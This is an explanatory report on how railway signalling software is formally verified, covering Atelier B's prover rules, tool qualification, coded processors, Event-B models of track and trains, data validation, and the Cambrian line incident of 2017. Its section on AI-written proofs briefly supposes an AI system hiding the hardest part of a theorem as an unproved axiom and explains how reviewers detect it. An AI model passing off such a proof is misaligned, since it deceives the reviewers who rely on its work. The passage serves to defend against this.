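Calling the library's functions in random order would not solve the problem. A program that reads data before opening it, for instance, may crash because of its own error, and the proof would fail even though the library is sound. RATP's engineers had the same difficulty when their model of a train control system produced false counterexamples.

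Lim and colleagues therefore propose "verification harnesses", which turn each input into a sequence of calls and allow every sequence that the library's rules permit. In the example, the harness would allow any number of reads of any permitted length, as long as the data is open, so trying to prove it would expose the bug. Such a proof is harder because it has to cover sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls. The team released harnesses for 29 libraries as open proof challenges.

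AI can also help write specifications. In this project, one AI agent studied each library's code and documentation to find its rules. A second wrote the harness, and a third translated the rules about call order into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no read before an open". A final stage reconciled the results, and the researchers then checked the harnesses by hand.

Checking by hand matters because an agent that learns the rules from the code can copy its mistakes. In the reading example, the agent might conclude that callers are allowed to read only once, and the proof would miss the bug. RATP had the same worry about SACEM's postconditions. Documentation gives the agent some independent evidence, but only if it is accurate and complete.

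Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same shift. It describes proofs of cryptographic theorems from a 30-page paper. The company found the "trusted base", the part that people have to get right themselves, harder to write than the proofs. Reviewers checked it by comparing each formal theorem with its English version. Specifying the theorems precisely also uncovered a technical error in the cryptography paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger privacy guarantee than one of its protocols provided.

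Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a developer at Anthropic who asked Claude to formalise a piece of software and received 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run does not show the software is correct, because nobody has settled what "correct" means for it. They also note that a formal model can make up for some of the effort of building it before anyone completes a proof, because engineers can use it to generate tests or check later versions.

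Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, and Lim and colleagues build the harnesses they recommend, so both have an interest in the view that specifications deserve more attention. The reading example doesn't depend on their authority, though, because any reader can follow the two calls and see that the proof misses the bug.

### Which costs remain for a railway

If AI had done all of Meteor's guided proofs, it would have saved between 150 and 450 person-days under the assumptions above. Atelier B's prover had already done the other 92% of the proofs. Reducing the effort of writing proofs therefore changes less for an established B user than for a project like seL4, where verification took ten times as long as building the software. Railways that never adopted B may gain more, because AI could help them prove handwritten programs that existing translators handle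 badly.

In proofs done after development, AI could also suggest the lemmas that engineers need when a solver's result is indeterminate. This is safe because the solver must prove each lemma, so a false suggestion only wastes time. But the solver does not prove assumptions about the railway. If AI suggests assuming that a radio message never arrives more than two seconds late, an engineer has to find out whether that is true.

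Modelling a program's surroundings also still takes a lot of work in ordinary software. OSS-Verify's proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, while most PCs and many servers run the same libraries on x86 processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls x86 notably more difficult to model. That project uses AI models guided by human experts, and aims to build a framework that later proofs can reuse. Once a processor has been modelled, proofs about any program that runs on it can use the same model. A railway can also reuse a model of its signalling computer, but each new type of radio, train or operating rule may need further modelling.

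Acceptance also takes human time. According to Lim and colleagues, nobody needs to review OSS-Verify's proofs line by line, provided that the theorem states the right thing, the models match the real machine and operating system, and the proof checker is sound. A railway assessor would have to judge the equivalents of all three, and at SIL 3 and 4 the supplier would still have to run its tests. None of the 2026 projects went through such an approval. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". An assessor would have to establish what the supplier meant by it before relying on the proof.

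## Why trust the tools that make the proofs?

An assessor who relies on a proof also relies on the software that produced it. In a B development, four software tools and a processor lie between the specification and the brakes. In the earlier spacing example, a train may advance d metres only if f + d + m ≤ b, where the safety margin m is 50 metres. An error in any of the five could let it go too far:

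| Tool | Its task | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation generator | Works out which statements need a proof | It omits the obligation for granting a request, so nobody notices that the programmer forgot the margin |
| Prover | Proves the statements | It accepts the false statement 150 ≤ 100 |
| Translator | Turns the last B version into Ada | It writes f + d ≤ b, without the margin |
| Compiler | Turns Ada into machine instructions | It compares the wrong two numbers |
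| Processor | Executes the instructions | One flipped bit changes the margin from 50 to 18 |

A bug in the obligation generator or the prover does not change the program, so it does no harm if the programmer wrote the right condition. But a faulty translator, compiler or processor can make a correct program behave incorrectly.

### Three classes of tool

Tool qualification is the evidence that engineers can rely on a tool for the part it plays in a safety argument. Since 2011, the European software standard has divided tools into three classes according to the damage they could do:

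| Class | What the tool can do | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot affect the program or its data | Text editor | None about its output |
| T2 | Can miss a fault but cannot insert one | Prover | Reasons for choosing it, its possible failures and how to handle them, and a manual that defines its behaviour |
| T3 | Contributes to the program or its data | Compiler | The same, plus evidence that its output is right or that something else detects its errors |

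For a T3 tool, this extra evidence can include a history of successful use on similar projects, tests of the tool itself, or a second version of the program, produced differently, that exposes the tool's errors.

A prover that misses some faults does harm only when a program contains one of them. Suppose that one program in ten has a dangerous fault and the prover misses one such fault in a hundred. Then one program in a thousand passes the prover with a dangerous fault. A translator that introduces a dangerous fault into one program in a hundred affects ten times as many programs, and it does so after the proof is finished.

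This comparison holds only if other checks follow the proof. Matra dropped its unit tests on Meteor's proved software, which left fewer chances to catch errors the prover missed. A prover stays in class T2 even when a supplier uses it in place of other checks.

The software that did most of the refinement for the Roissy shuttle is harder to classify. Its output ends up in the program, which fits the definition of T3. But the engineers then proved that output against the specification, and a wrong refinement would have failed the proof. The translator to Ada runs after the last proof, so the proofs can't catch its errors and another safeguard is needed.

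### What the certificates cover

Atelier B was not itself formally developed. Its prover consists of an inference engine, which applies rules, and a database of rules. According to Lecomte and colleagues, it gained its railway certification after experts reviewed the engine and the core rules.

The data validation tools that grew out of CLEARSY's work are also certified as compliant with T2 and T3. A tool that only checks data would need no more than T2. Even a certified tool can apply a badly written rule, so independent engineers read each rule and run test scenarios to show that it reports every class of error it should.

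One T3 tool, a compiler, was built with the B method. All of its more than 300,000 lines of Ada were generated from B models. It prepares safety-critical applications for another program to run, so a mistake in it could produce a faulty application.

A certificate can also cover a product rather than a tool. Atelier B 4.2 was central to the SIL 4 certificate for platform screen door controllers installed in Stockholm in 2017. Another supplier that uses Atelier B must still justify that choice for its own project.

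### Rules that engineers add to the prover

No prover can settle every statement that engineers can write in B, so Atelier B lets them add their own rules. Jacquel (2013), in *Automatisation des preuves pour la vérification des règles de l'Atelier B*, reports that Meteor's engineers added 1,400. A simple prover within Atelier B proved 900 of these, and experts proved the other 500 by hand. The typical train protection program that Lecomte and colleagues describe needed 3,000 added rules, and engineers had to prove about 450 of them by hand. An engineer writes each of these hand proofs in ordinary language, and a third party checks it.

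A false rule can let the prover accept a false statement. One of Jacquel's examples looks harmless: if x = a is among the assumptions, replace x with a. Here is what happens when the prover applies it to this obligation:

```
Assume   n = 0
Prove    for every natural number n, n = 0
```

The statement is false, because 1 is a natural number. The rule replaces the last n with 0, which gives the true statement "for every natural number n, 0 = 0". This replacement is invalid because n stands for one particular number in the assumption but for any number in the statement. A correct version of the rule needs an extra condition to prevent this.

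Leaving out brackets can cause trouble too. Most logicians take "a or b and c" to mean "a or (b and c)", but Atelier B parses it as "(a or b) and c". Another of Jacquel's rules concludes "not a" from "not (a or b and c)". This is right under the usual reading, but under Atelier B's it fails when a is true and c is false.

Jacquel worked with Siemens to recheck its database of added rules, which also contained rules supplied with Atelier B. The software translated each rule into the language of Coq, the proof checker now called Rocq. It then checked that the rule combined only compatible kinds of object, that every expression in it had a meaning, and that the rule followed from the basic laws of B. The number of rules fell at each stage:

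| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| In the database | 5,077 |
| Translated | 3,017 |
| Kinds of object worked out | 2,972 |
| Kinds of object proved compatible | 2,409 |
| Expressions proved meaningful | 2,031 |
| Proof of the rule found | 1,443 |

Most of the rules that dropped out were not known to be wrong. Nearly 2,000 contained operations the software could not yet translate, such as taking the minimum of a set.

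Jacquel found 11 false rules, only two of which Siemens had known about. One had a misplaced bracket and could never have been applied, six mixed incompatible kinds of object, and the search for a proof produced a counterexample to each of the other four. Every rule that Siemens had wrongly approved had passed a check by hand.

Engineers had to redo the proofs that used a false rule, and some of these needed considerable changes. In other cases the rule's missing condition was already among the obligation's assumptions, so the proof was still sound. Siemens did not have to change any B model. So the false rules had weakened the evidence, but as far as anyone found, no fault in a program had gone undetected because of them.

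Eleven out of 5,077 is about one rule in 460, but there may have been more false rules, because the new software neither proved nor refuted up to 3,600. Siemens also tried the software on the 298 rules of a project still in development. It proved 119 and found one false rule, which lacked the condition that a certain set must not be empty. The developers could correct their work before finishing it, which is much cheaper than doing so afterwards.

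### A small checker for a large prover

Jacquel's work also shows how to use a prover without trusting it. An automatic prover called Zenon searches for a proof and writes down the steps, and Coq checks them. Checking is much easier than searching. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, even if the factors came from an unreliable source.

If the prover, Zenon, makes a mistake, the checker, Coq, rejects the proof and the engineers lose some time. They need to trust only the checker, which can be far smaller than the prover because it does not have to search for proofs. Experts can examine a small program more thoroughly, and they do not have to re-examine it whenever someone improves the prover.

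The same approach works for the SAT solvers that check finished interlockings. When a solver finds values that make a formula true, a simple program can insert them and confirm the result. When it finds none, it can record its reasoning for a checker. Suppose the formula requires all three of these statements to be true:

```
1   L or T
2   (not L) or T
3   not T
```

If L is false, statement 1 requires T. If L is true, statement 2 requires T. Either way T must be true, which contradicts statement 3, so no values of L and T satisfy all the statements. The record for a real interlocking can be enormous, but the checker only needs to confirm one small step at a time.

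Jacquel had not completed this arrangement for all the rules. The figure of 1,443 counts proofs that an extended version of Zenon found, whether or not Coq had rechecked them. A separate method that worked entirely inside Coq proved 856 rules.

Rechecking also does not help with a faulty obligation generator. If the generator omits a statement, the checker never receives a proof of it. Solvers from outside Atelier B raise another problem, because someone has to translate the obligations into their language. Lecomte and colleagues describe a feature that uses such solvers to find which assumptions a proof needs, then automatically adds a rule to the prover. That rule needs the same scrutiny as one written by an engineer.

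### Two translations of one model

Engineers can guard against translation errors by translating a model twice by different means and comparing the results. Siemens used two independent translators from B to Ada. Lecomte and colleagues describe how CLEARSY took the idea further in a platform for small safety-critical programs.

Two chains of tools translate the B model into machine instructions. One translates it into the language C and then uses an ordinary commercial compiler. The other uses a compiler that CLEARSY wrote specially, which goes through assembly language instead of C. Two processors each run both programs, so four copies calculate every result. Each processor compares its own two results, and then the processors compare results with each other. If a copy disagrees, the processor at fault restarts.

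| Source of the error | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| One chain of tools | The two programs on each processor disagree |
| A fault in one processor | The two processors disagree |
| The B model | Nothing, because all four copies give the same wrong answer |

The chains could also share a mistake if their developers misunderstood the B language in the same way, and the comparison would not detect it. The comparison also cannot detect a fault in the wiring to the brakes or doors, so the platform reads its outputs back to check that its commands took effect. If it can no longer change an output, it has to shut down. It also regularly tests every processor instruction against known answers.

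CLEARSY kept the platform simple to make all this practical. Programs run in a fixed cycle without an operating system and use only whole numbers, true-or-false values and tables of these, which is enough for a light-rail interlocking.

### The coded processor

SACEM's designers used a coded processor to detect errors without a second processor. *Hardware Error Detection Using AN-Codes* (Schiffel, 2011) explains the arithmetic behind it.

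If every value is multiplied by 7 before the processor calculates with it, 12 becomes 84 and 5 becomes 35. The processor adds these and gets 119, which is divisible by 7 and stands for 17. If a fault changes 119 to 118, dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, and a checker rejects the result.

A single flipped bit changes a number by 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two. None of these is divisible by 7, so the checker catches every such error. Multiplying by 8 would be much worse because 12 would become 96, and one flipped bit could change 96 to 32, which is still divisible by 8. A random wrong number has about one chance in seven of passing the check. With a multiplier of about a billion, the chance would be about one in a billion.

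This code still misses some errors. If the processor adds 84 to itself instead of to 35, it gets 168, which is also divisible by 7. The coded processor therefore adds to each value a signature, which is a small number that identifies the variable, and the current value of a clock, which changes every cycle.

Suppose the signatures of the two variables are 1 and 2 and the clock is at 1. The value 12 becomes 84 + 1 + 1 = 86, and 5 becomes 35 + 2 + 1 = 38. Their sum should leave a remainder of 5, which is the total of the signatures and clock values:

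| What the processor adds | Sum | Remainder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right values, 86 + 38 | 124 | 5 | Accepted |
| The first value twice, 86 + 86 | 172 | 4 | Rejected |
| An old second value from when the clock was at 0, 86 + 37 | 123 | 4 | Rejected |

In the real design, special hardware encodes each input as it arrives. An ordinary processor runs the program on the encoded values, and a separate device checks the outputs and decodes them. If a remainder is wrong, this device blocks the output and puts the output lines into a safe state. A result that arrives too late also fails the check, because the clock value has changed.

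Software tools work out the expected signature of every output from the source code, before the compiler runs. If the compiler then swaps two variables or drops an instruction, the running program will very probably produce wrong signatures. The program also contains corrections that give an output the same signature whichever branch of an IF statement applies, so a jump to the wrong branch makes the signature wrong. Siemens could therefore use an ordinary compiler without trusting it. The checking device and the clock still have to work correctly, but they are much simpler than a compiler or a processor.

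Dollé writes in *Vital Software* that the coded processor detects any run-time error caused by a compiler error or hardware failure. Schiffel says more cautiously that it detects errors with high probability, which fits the arithmetic better. Schiffel also points out that the published method for checking loops would not detect that the processor had skipped a loop entirely, though Siemens may have solved this without publishing the solution. Schiffel found no published measurements of how many errors the system catches or how much it slows a program down. Schiffel was developing an alternative, but the lack of published measurements is a fair criticism of a system that has protected passengers since 1988.

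The technique also stops programmers from writing programs that request extra memory while running, because the tools must be able to determine in advance how data will move through the program. Train controllers that repeat the same calculation every cycle can work within this limit, but most ordinary software could not.

### Proofs written by AI

A proof checker removes the need to trust an AI author, just as Coq removes the need to trust Zenon. It can check a proof even if the AI system is dishonest or nobody understands how the system found the proof. This helps most with very long proofs, such as Anthropic's AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of Lean according to SiliconANGLE.

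People still have to review the statement that the system proved. For Fermat's theorem this is easy, because the statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A statement about a train controller takes far more work to review, because it includes a specification and a model of the railway.

Reviewers also have to check what a proof assumes. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add an axiom, which is an unproved assumption. An AI system could add the hardest part of a theorem as an axiom and prove the rest correctly. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reviewer can find an added one quickly. An added axiom carries the same risk as an unproved rule in Atelier B. However, a Lean proof normally needs only a few standard axioms, while Siemens had thousands of rules to check.

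A program with a correct proof can still fail because of faults in the software it runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs and finding a buffer overflow. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover.

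Developers can choose which tools they have to trust. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to protect privacy by adding random noise to data, avoids the Lean compiler. A custom tool extracts the code instead, so users have to trust that tool but not the compiler (slides by Lean, 2026). For SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, engineers write ordinary code in Rust, and a program called Aeneas translates it into Lean for the proofs. If Aeneas mistranslates something, the proof is about a different program from the one that runs. RATP takes the same risk when it translates a supplier's code for PERF.

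OSS-Verify's proofs are about machine instructions, so they also don't depend on trusting the compiler, but they don't cover hardware errors. A flipped bit could still make a proved library fail, whereas a coded processor would very probably detect the error.

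## What must be true outside the program for the proof to hold?

Reliable tools can prove that a train controller's code meets its specification. But whether trains collide also depends on wheels, brakes, radio messages and staff. The specification relies on assumptions about all of these, and if one is false, two trains can collide even though the proof is correct.

This can happen in the earlier spacing example. The program grants an advance of d metres only if f + d + m ≤ b, where f is the measured front of the rear train, m is a margin of 50 metres and b is the back of the train ahead. The proof assumes that the real front, a, is never beyond f. Suppose the computer measures distance by counting wheel turns, and the wheels slide during braking. They turn too little, so the count falls short:

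| | According to the computer | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the rear train | f = 410 m | a = 470 m |
| Back of the train ahead | 500 m | 500 m |
| Gap | 90 m | 30 m |

The program grants an advance of 40 metres, because 410 + 40 + 50 = 500. Only 30 metres are left, so the trains collide. The proof is still correct, because it only covers cases in which a ≤ f.

Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that RATP could almost consider its safety-critical software mastered, but that this was far from true of whole systems.

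### Modelling the railway in Event-B

Event-B, a descendant of the B method, lets engineers include the program's surroundings in the model. Each event has a condition under which it can happen and an action that changes the model's variables. Some events describe equipment, such as a computer sending a movement limit. Others describe a train rolling forward, a radio message arriving late or a signaller cancelling a route. Engineers do not turn the model into code, so it can contain information that no computer has, such as a train's real position.

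In this invented event, the train moves x metres and the computer adds y metres to the measured position:

```
INVARIANT   a ≤ f
EVENT       train_moves(x, y)
CONDITION   x ≤ y
ACTION      a := a + x,  f := f + y
```

The proof obligation is a + x ≤ f + y, which follows from a ≤ f and x ≤ y. The proof fails without x ≤ y. For example, if a = f = 0 and the train moves 10 metres (x) while the computer adds 8 (y), a becomes 10 and f becomes 8, which breaks the invariant a ≤ f. The condition x ≤ y is an assumption about wheels and sensors that no equipment enforces. The engineers must state it to complete the proof, and a specialist can then judge it.

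*New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification* (Sabatier and Burdy, 2013) gives an example that involves staff. A signaller cancels a route while a train is approaching. The signal turns red, but the points beyond it stay locked for a fixed delay longer than the train needs to stop. If the train passes the signal before stopping, a track circuit detects it and the points stay locked.

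This reasoning assumes that either the driver can see the signal or the track circuit can detect the train at every moment. On a real line, the driver loses sight of the signal shortly before reaching it, and the track circuit may begin slightly beyond it. A train standing between these two places when the signaller cancels the route could stay there until the delay has ended, then move onto unlocked points. The track circuit must therefore begin very close to the signal.

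### New York's Flushing line

Thales won the contract for the Flushing line's CBTC system in 2010. According to CLEARSY (2013), New York City Transit itself decided to obtain a mathematical proof of the system's safety, and CLEARSY carried out the proof.

The engineers had to prove that trains could not collide, derail on unlocked or wrongly set points, or run too fast. For the first two hazards, they defined a protection zone around each train. The train must be inside its zone, and its own brakes must be able to keep it there. The definition specifies brakes because hitting the train ahead could also keep a train inside its zone. The zone must contain no unlocked points or other obstacles, and no two zones may overlap. The engineers then proved that every event that changes a zone, such as a signal clearing, preserves these conditions.

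This proof relies on separate proofs about train positions, braking and train tracking, each with its own assumptions. The position proof assumes, for example, that the two axles used for measurement never slip together undetected. The braking proof assumes that the brakes always deliver a guaranteed minimum force and that the track database records slopes correctly, since a downhill slope can double the stopping distance.

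The engineers found that some assumptions that had seemed obvious could fail. One was that the wheels on a measuring axle with brakes but no motor could never turn faster than the train moves. They can if they are turning fast on a slippery rail and the train slows sharply. Sabatier and Burdy report that such cases are considered unrealistic, but specialists have to make that judgement because a prover cannot.

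The formal proof also exposed a case that nobody had checked. If a train first rolled backwards while its motors were still pushing, the braking calculation could be wrong. The line's real slopes probably made this impossible.

CLEARSY recorded the assumptions in a "book of assumptions", a set of five documents in plain English. For each assumption, the book gives a precise definition, the kind of specialist who could confirm it and a way to derive tests. CLEARSY also met Thales and the operator by teleconference for about four hours every two weeks, so the designers could correct unrealistic assumptions early.

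About half of CLEARSY's effort went into working out with the designers why the system was safe. Modelling and proof in B took a third, and documents and proofreading took the rest. The proof covered the control algorithms but not the program code or the interlocking's relay circuits, so those had to be checked separately.

A second New York project covered CBTC equipment from any supplier that follows the operator's interface specifications. CLEARSY reused large parts of the Flushing models. Ter Beek and colleagues say it could do this because the models left out implementation details. The project took less than half as much work as the first. CLEARSY did not know each supplier's internal design, so it wrote "proof requests" stating which properties the supplier's equipment must have, and under what conditions.

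### Octys and Urbalis 400

A system can be unsafe even when every part meets its specification. RATP faced this risk with Octys, its CBTC system with interchangeable parts from different suppliers. *Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes a function in which the danger comes from timing.

A failed track circuit shows its section as occupied, which is safe but holds up traffic. Octys can compensate by tracking trains itself. The interlocking then treats a section as free if either the track circuit or the tracking function reports it free. It therefore registers a train only when both have reported the section occupied, which takes longer than the roughly 200 milliseconds a track circuit needs.

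As a train moves from one section to the next, the old section might register as free before the new one registers as occupied. The interlocking would briefly have no record of the train and could unlock the points ahead of it. Let L be the train's length and v its speed, and start the clock when its front enters the new section:

```
New section registers as occupied    at the latest at    Tmax
Rear of the train leaves old section                     L / v
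Old section registers as free        at the earliest at  L / v + Tmin

Safe if   Tmax ≤ L / v + Tmin,   so   Tmax − Tmin ≤ L / v
```

The shortest train at the highest speed gives the strictest limit. A 75-metre train at 20 metres per second covers its own length in 3.75 seconds. If Tmax were 5 seconds and Tmin half a second, the old section could register as free after 4.25 seconds, leaving the train unregistered for up to 0.75 seconds.

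Déharbe and colleagues found that Octys's real values satisfy the condition, but that the design documents did not explicitly state the condition or the argument for it. Octys was therefore safe in this respect, but an engineer who later changed one of the delays might have made it unsafe without noticing.

Because of radio delays, the trackside zone controller knows only where a train was a few seconds ago. When a signal turns red, the controller therefore cannot always tell whether the train has passed it or a signaller has cancelled the route in an emergency. Braking the train immediately every time would cause many needless stops, but waiting too long might let a train run onto unlocked points. The engineers used the proof to calculate the latest safe moment to order braking.

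They also checked that the proof failed when they removed any of the necessary assumptions. If the proof never used a requirement marked as safety-critical, they asked the designers what it was for, because the model might have missed something. The work was still unfinished in 2017. Neither this account nor Sabatier and Burdy's describes a dangerous design fault that the proof found, so the clearest documented benefit is the list of assumptions.

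Alstom had already used B to prove that the zone controller software in its Urbalis 400 system met its specification. As ter Beek and colleagues explain, that proof could not show that the specified algorithms kept trains safe. The B model contained the protection envelope that the software calculates around each train, but not the train's real position. CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built an Event-B model that included both. For software with 12,000 lines of executable code, they proved that the envelope always covers the track the train really occupies.

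### Configuration data

As on Meteor, proofs of generic software rely on assumptions about the configuration data loaded into it. *Improving Railway Data Validation with ProB*, by Falampin, Le-Dang and colleagues, gives the example of Siemens's stopping-distance calculation, whose proof assumes slopes between −5% and +5%. Engineers have to check that every slope in the data is within this range and that the data matches the real track.

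Siemens's software for the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico relied on about 300 such assumptions. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues report in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* that Atelier B, whose prover was not designed for tables with thousands of entries, ran out of memory on about 80 of them. Siemens checked these assumptions by hand in about one person-month. Lecomte and colleagues note that data also changes during a project, as real measurements replace design values and engineers alter the layout after tests on site.

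Tools such as OVADO and ProB insert the actual data into each rule and calculate whether the rule holds. Slides from Atelier B (2023) contain a rule about signals. In words, if a signal stands in an interlocking's zone, that interlocking's list of signals must include it. A simplified version in logic is:

```
For every signal s and every interlocking k:
    position(s) ∈ zone(k)  ⇒  s ∈ signals(k)
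```

The symbol ∈ means "is in" and ⇒ means "implies". Suppose an interlocking's zone runs from 0 to 1,000 metres and a signal stands at 900 metres but is missing from the list. The left side is true and the right side is false, so the tool reports the signal. If the data wrongly places the signal at 1,100 metres, the left side is false, so the rule holds and the tool reports nothing. The rule only compares one part of the data with another, so somebody has to measure the track to find the wrong position.

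Automatic checks are much faster than manual ones. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (Lecomte, Burdy and Leuschel, 2012) reports that checking 100,000 items of data against 200 rules by hand usually took more than six months. In a first test on data from Paris metro line 13, the OVADO tool checked 125 rules in five minutes.

In the San Juan trial, ProB found the same four errors in the data that Siemens had already found by hand. The university team running ProB did not know that the data contained any errors, and at first suspected a bug in the tool. On Paris line 1, ProB found that 12 of 2,024 required properties were false, and Siemens corrected the problems before delivery.

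Ter Beek and colleagues report a more striking result from a first test, on a line they do not name, in which Siemens used deliberately corrupted data. Siemens expected three errors and ProB found four, so the researchers conclude that manual review had missed at least one real defect. The San Juan trial was also a first test that found four errors, but the people who ran it wrote that Siemens knew about all of them. If the two accounts describe the same trial, the participants' version is more reliable, and ProB only matched the manual check. There is better evidence from Algiers, where ProB disproved a complicated property that Atelier B had been unable to settle.

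A data check covers only the rules that somebody has written. Lecomte and Germain (2026), in *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, took 147 rules from the specifications of ETCS, the European train control system for main lines. Track data alone was enough to check only 43 of them. Most of the others require decoding the messages sent to trains, simulating the on-board computer or knowing the operating procedures.

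In that project, Claude drafts the rules and people review each one. The team ran 42 of them on data with planted errors. Seven detected planted errors, 28 passed, and seven had nothing to check because the data contained none of the objects they concern. The tool reports this last result separately so nobody mistakes it for a pass.

### Who checks the assumptions in service?

Once a line is open, its operator has to keep the proof's assumptions true. They fall into four main types, and the last column of this table suggests who is best placed to check each:

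| Type | Example | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The emergency brakes always reach a minimum force | Brake and wheel specialists, using tests and records of wheel slides |
| Data | The slopes in the database match the track | Surveyors on site, and signalling engineers who rerun the data checks after every change |
| Operating rules | A driver who restarts a failed train by hand proceeds on sight to the next signal | The operator's trainers and supervisors |
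| Maintenance | The on-board computer has the right wheel diameter | Depot staff, whenever they reprofile or replace wheels |

An assumption can belong to more than one type. For example, railways use an operating rule to keep rust from stopping their track circuits from detecting trains. Maintenance can also make a measurement wrong. If staff fit wheels 3% larger and leave the old diameter in the computer, the train travels 1,030 metres for every 1,000 the computer records. The train's real front can then pass f, as it did when the wheels slid.

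No physical assumption is certain to hold. Sabatier and Burdy argue that if an accident must be rarer than 10⁻⁹ per hour, each assumption must fail at least as rarely. Even that may not be enough when a proof has many assumptions. If any one of 20 could cause an accident by failing, and each fails 10⁻⁹ times per hour, the combined rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, above the limit for SIL 4.

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one lapse in 114,000 years, and staff cannot follow a rule that reliably. The safety case therefore has to show that the situation is rare or that something else limits the harm. In New York, for example, trackside devices called trip stops brake a train if it passes a red signal.

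Changes outside the software can also make an assumption false. If RATP bought shorter trains for an Octys line, its engineers would have to check the track-circuit delays again.

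## What failures remained?

According to RATP, the oldest proved systems in Paris have excellent safety records. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that SACEM had shown no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of service, and that Meteor's software had never needed modification. Atelier B (2023) reports that nobody had found a bug in Meteor's safety-critical software by 2009.

RATP would probably be the first to hear of a dangerous failure on its own trains. But neither claim comes from an independent body, and Bonvoisin doesn't explain how RATP looked for unsafe behaviour.

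A limited search found no public report of an accident or dangerous failure caused by proved signalling software. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because railways rarely publish reports of dangerous failures that hurt nobody. Even a published case might be hard to recognise. For example, official accounts of three recent incidents, in Wales, Hong Kong and Singapore, do not state whether anyone had proved the software that failed.

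### What a clean record can establish

If 60 trains ran 18 hours a day for 26 years without a dangerous failure, they would accumulate about 10 million failure-free train-hours (60 × 18 × 365 × 26). These are round figures for illustration, not RATP's own.

By the earlier testing formula, e^(−λt), this clean record rules out a rate above about 3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence. But that limit is about 30 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 4 and falls in the SIL 2 band.

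The same formula gives the chance that a fleet like this would have a clean record at different failure rates:

| True rate per hour | Expected failures in 26 years | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 36% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 0.004% |

A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour would almost certainly have produced at least one failure. At 10⁻⁷, ten times too high for SIL 4, about one fleet in three would still have had none. To bring the 95% confidence limit down to 10⁻⁸, the 60 trains would have to run without a failure for about 760 years, or some 1,750 trains for 26 years.

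The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every dangerous failure and that the operating hours are representative. Trains on one line meet much the same situations every day, so a fault triggered only by an unusual sequence of events may not appear for decades. That line's record is poor evidence about another line, where the same sequence may be common.

Nor does a clean record show that proof was responsible for it, since RATP also tested both SACEM and Meteor extensively.

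### The Cambrian line, 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, a train in Wales passed through a 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was meant to give people using a level crossing time to see trains coming. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch published its findings in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

Drivers on this line read their speed limits from a screen in the cab. A computer called the radio block centre sends the limits to each train. Signallers enter temporary restrictions in a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre.

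The radio block centre had restarted the night before, after a train requested a piece of track that was now part of another train's movement permission. It was designed to restart as a safe response to an unexpected request, and did so 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary restrictions because the radio block centre kept them in volatile memory. GEST should then have resent them.

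It did not, because the operation thread, a part of its program, had stopped. The database held each restriction in two forms under a shared identifier, one giving the location in kilometres and the other giving the distance from a track beacon. Laboratory tests showed that the thread stopped if it read a pair whose identifiers no longer matched. RAIB considers such corruption the probable cause but could not confirm it, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

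Signallers had to compare the restrictions on their display with a printed list before letting trains run again. The same thread also supplied the display. Once it had stopped, the display kept the data from before the restart and marked all seven restrictions as loaded. In a simplified form, the check worked like this:

```
E   restrictions the signallers have entered            7
D   restrictions on the display                         7   (old data)
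H   restrictions the radio block centre really holds    0

Signallers check    D = E      true
Trains need         H = E      false
```

The check protects trains only if D = H, which was false while the thread was stopped.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had added the signallers' check because GEST met only SIL 2, while the speed data had to meet SIL 4. Suppose GEST lost the restrictions 10⁻⁶ times per hour and signallers overlooked one loss in 1,000. If the two failures were independent, trains would run without the restrictions 10⁻⁹ times per hour. When a shared thread causes both failures, signallers cannot notice the loss, so the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

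The specifications required the display to show what the radio block centre held, but did not require separate paths for the display data and the upload data. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements for a team in Spain, which probably did not know that the paths had to be separate. Other threads had alarms for failed data links, but nothing monitored the operation thread.

The client, Network Rail, reviewed these documents without noticing the gap. RAIB thinks it probably lacked the experience to review them rigorously enough. The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came closer to noticing it. Ansaldo's safety argument relied on a version of GEST for a French high-speed line. The assessor had seen no full independent assessment of that version, so it made an observation in its most serious category. It closed the observation after receiving comments by the French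 railway, SNCF, on an unfinished design. The French project later moved the restrictions to memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness there, but nobody made the change in Wales until after the incident.

RAIB describes no mathematical proof of GEST. Its report uses the phrase "formal methods", but apparently to mean the ordinary checks that the European standard requires at each stage of development.

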